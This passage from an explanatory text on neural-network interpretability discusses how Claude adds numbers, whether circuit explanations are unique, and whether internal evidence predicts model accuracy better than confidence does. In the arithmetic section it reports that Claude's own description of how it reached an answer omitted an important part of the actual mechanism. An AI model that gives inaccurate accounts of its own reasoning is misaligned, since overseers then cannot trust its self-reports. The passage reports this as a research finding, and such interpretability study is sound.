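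This shows that the feature affects the last digit Claude predicts, even outside arithmetic problems. It doesn't rule out the school method of adding and carrying, though. Both 6 + 9 and 9 + 9 carry a 1, so that method would also change the prediction from 1995 to 1998.

An experiment on 36 + 59 itself is more informative. The Anthropic researchers suppressed the feature for the final 6, which disrupted the path for the last digit but left the estimate of the sum's size mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. In the school method, the tens digit depends on the carry from the ones, so disrupting the ones should also have affected the tens. But suppressing the final 9 instead gave 91, which is harder to explain.

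Swapping in a feature for digits that add up to 5 without a carry, such as 2 and 3, would be a sharper test. The last digit would stay the same under either method. Claude should answer 85 if it carries, because it would lose the carried 1, but still answer 95 if it estimates the size separately.

Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that they mainly present the successes. The features also capture the network only incompletely, so it may do some carrying that the graph doesn't show. Even so, the graph is strong evidence that Claude's description left out an important part of how it got the answer.

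### Several internal accounts of one network

Looking inside a network doesn't guarantee a single answer either. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR. It had only two hidden layers of three neurons each, so they could list every *circuit*, or part of the network that connects its inputs to its output.

Researchers found 85 circuits in a neural network that each computed XOR perfectly on its own. They then tried to describe each neuron in these circuits as a logical step, such as "$a$ or $b$". On average, 536 different descriptions fitted each circuit's activations, for a total of more than 45,000.

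They also started with two algorithms for XOR and searched for neurons that could hold each algorithm's intermediate values. They found 159 assignments of values to neurons that passed every swap test. These included some for each algorithm, so the tests could not show which one the network used.

In the earlier swap between "not bad" and "good", we could tell the counting program and the case-by-case program apart because we knew where each value was stored. In a trained network, researchers have to find the values first, and if the search is flexible enough, they can find places that fit more than one algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any network matches any algorithm if the mapping between them can be arbitrarily complicated. A complicated enough mapping can, in effect, do the computation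 that the researcher hopes to find in the network.

Researchers usually avoid this by allowing only simple, linear mappings. That is sensible if networks store information linearly, but the conclusion then depends on that assumption as well as on the experiment.

It is unclear how far these results apply to language models. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of descriptions rose from 38 to 910,000. But when they trained a network on several logical tasks together, the number fell, at least up to four tasks. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, so a circuit can easily match it by accident. A language model's much larger size should allow more descriptions, but having to do many more things should reduce the number.

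Some evidence from language models agrees with the results from the toy networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different circuits can do the same job in Pythia models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, and *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reviews other work with similar findings. But the Pythia circuits were interchangeable in function despite having different parts, so researchers could disagree about which parts of a network matter and still agree on what it computes.

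Separately trained models also seem to share part of a mechanism for at least some behaviours. *Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* examined how six language models from four families match verbs to their subjects, as in "the dogs are". In all six, changing activity along a single internal direction steered the choice of verb. This doesn't show what the rest of each network does, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that every account of a model's internals is arbitrary.

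Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter standards, such as requiring an explanation to cover the whole network and to show that any part it leaves out has no effect. They also leave open whether explanations need to be unique, since one that predicts a model's behaviour or helps people control it may be useful even if another would do the same.

### When behaviour is enough

For many audits, the mechanism hardly matters. If changing only an applicant's race makes a bank's model reject a loan application, the auditor has found a problem that affects the applicant however the network represents race. The bank can retrain the model and repeat the same edits to check whether the problem is gone.

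Debugging is often similar. The researcher using the What-If Tool needed only a flat plot and a look at the code to find that a variable never reached the model.

Behaviour is less helpful for predicting what a model will do with unfamiliar inputs, as the "not very good" example showed. Huang and colleagues tested whether internal evidence helps with this by trying to predict which of Llama 3 8B's answers would be correct on five kinds of task. Their main method checks whether the model has computed the right intermediate value by copying that value into runs on other prompts and seeing whether the expected answer follows.

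Researchers compared a method based on the model's internals with the model's confidence, meaning the probability it gave to its own answer. They scored each method by how often it ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. One task was to complete sentences like "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to". When the researchers changed the language of the names, confidence scored 0.77 and the internal method scored 0.997. The internal method did best on eight of ten such changes to the inputs.

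Confidence performed better on ordinary multiple-choice exam questions, where it scored 0.81 and the best internal method scored 0.80. These questions cover many subjects, and researchers know little about how the model answers them, so the internal method was based on less knowledge of the mechanism.

This is good evidence that knowing part of a mechanism can help people predict a model, but weaker evidence that they need to look inside the model, because confidence is only one kind of behavioural evidence. The internal method ran the model several times for each question. A fairer behavioural baseline would have used the same number of runs on reworded versions of the question and measured how often the answer stayed the same.
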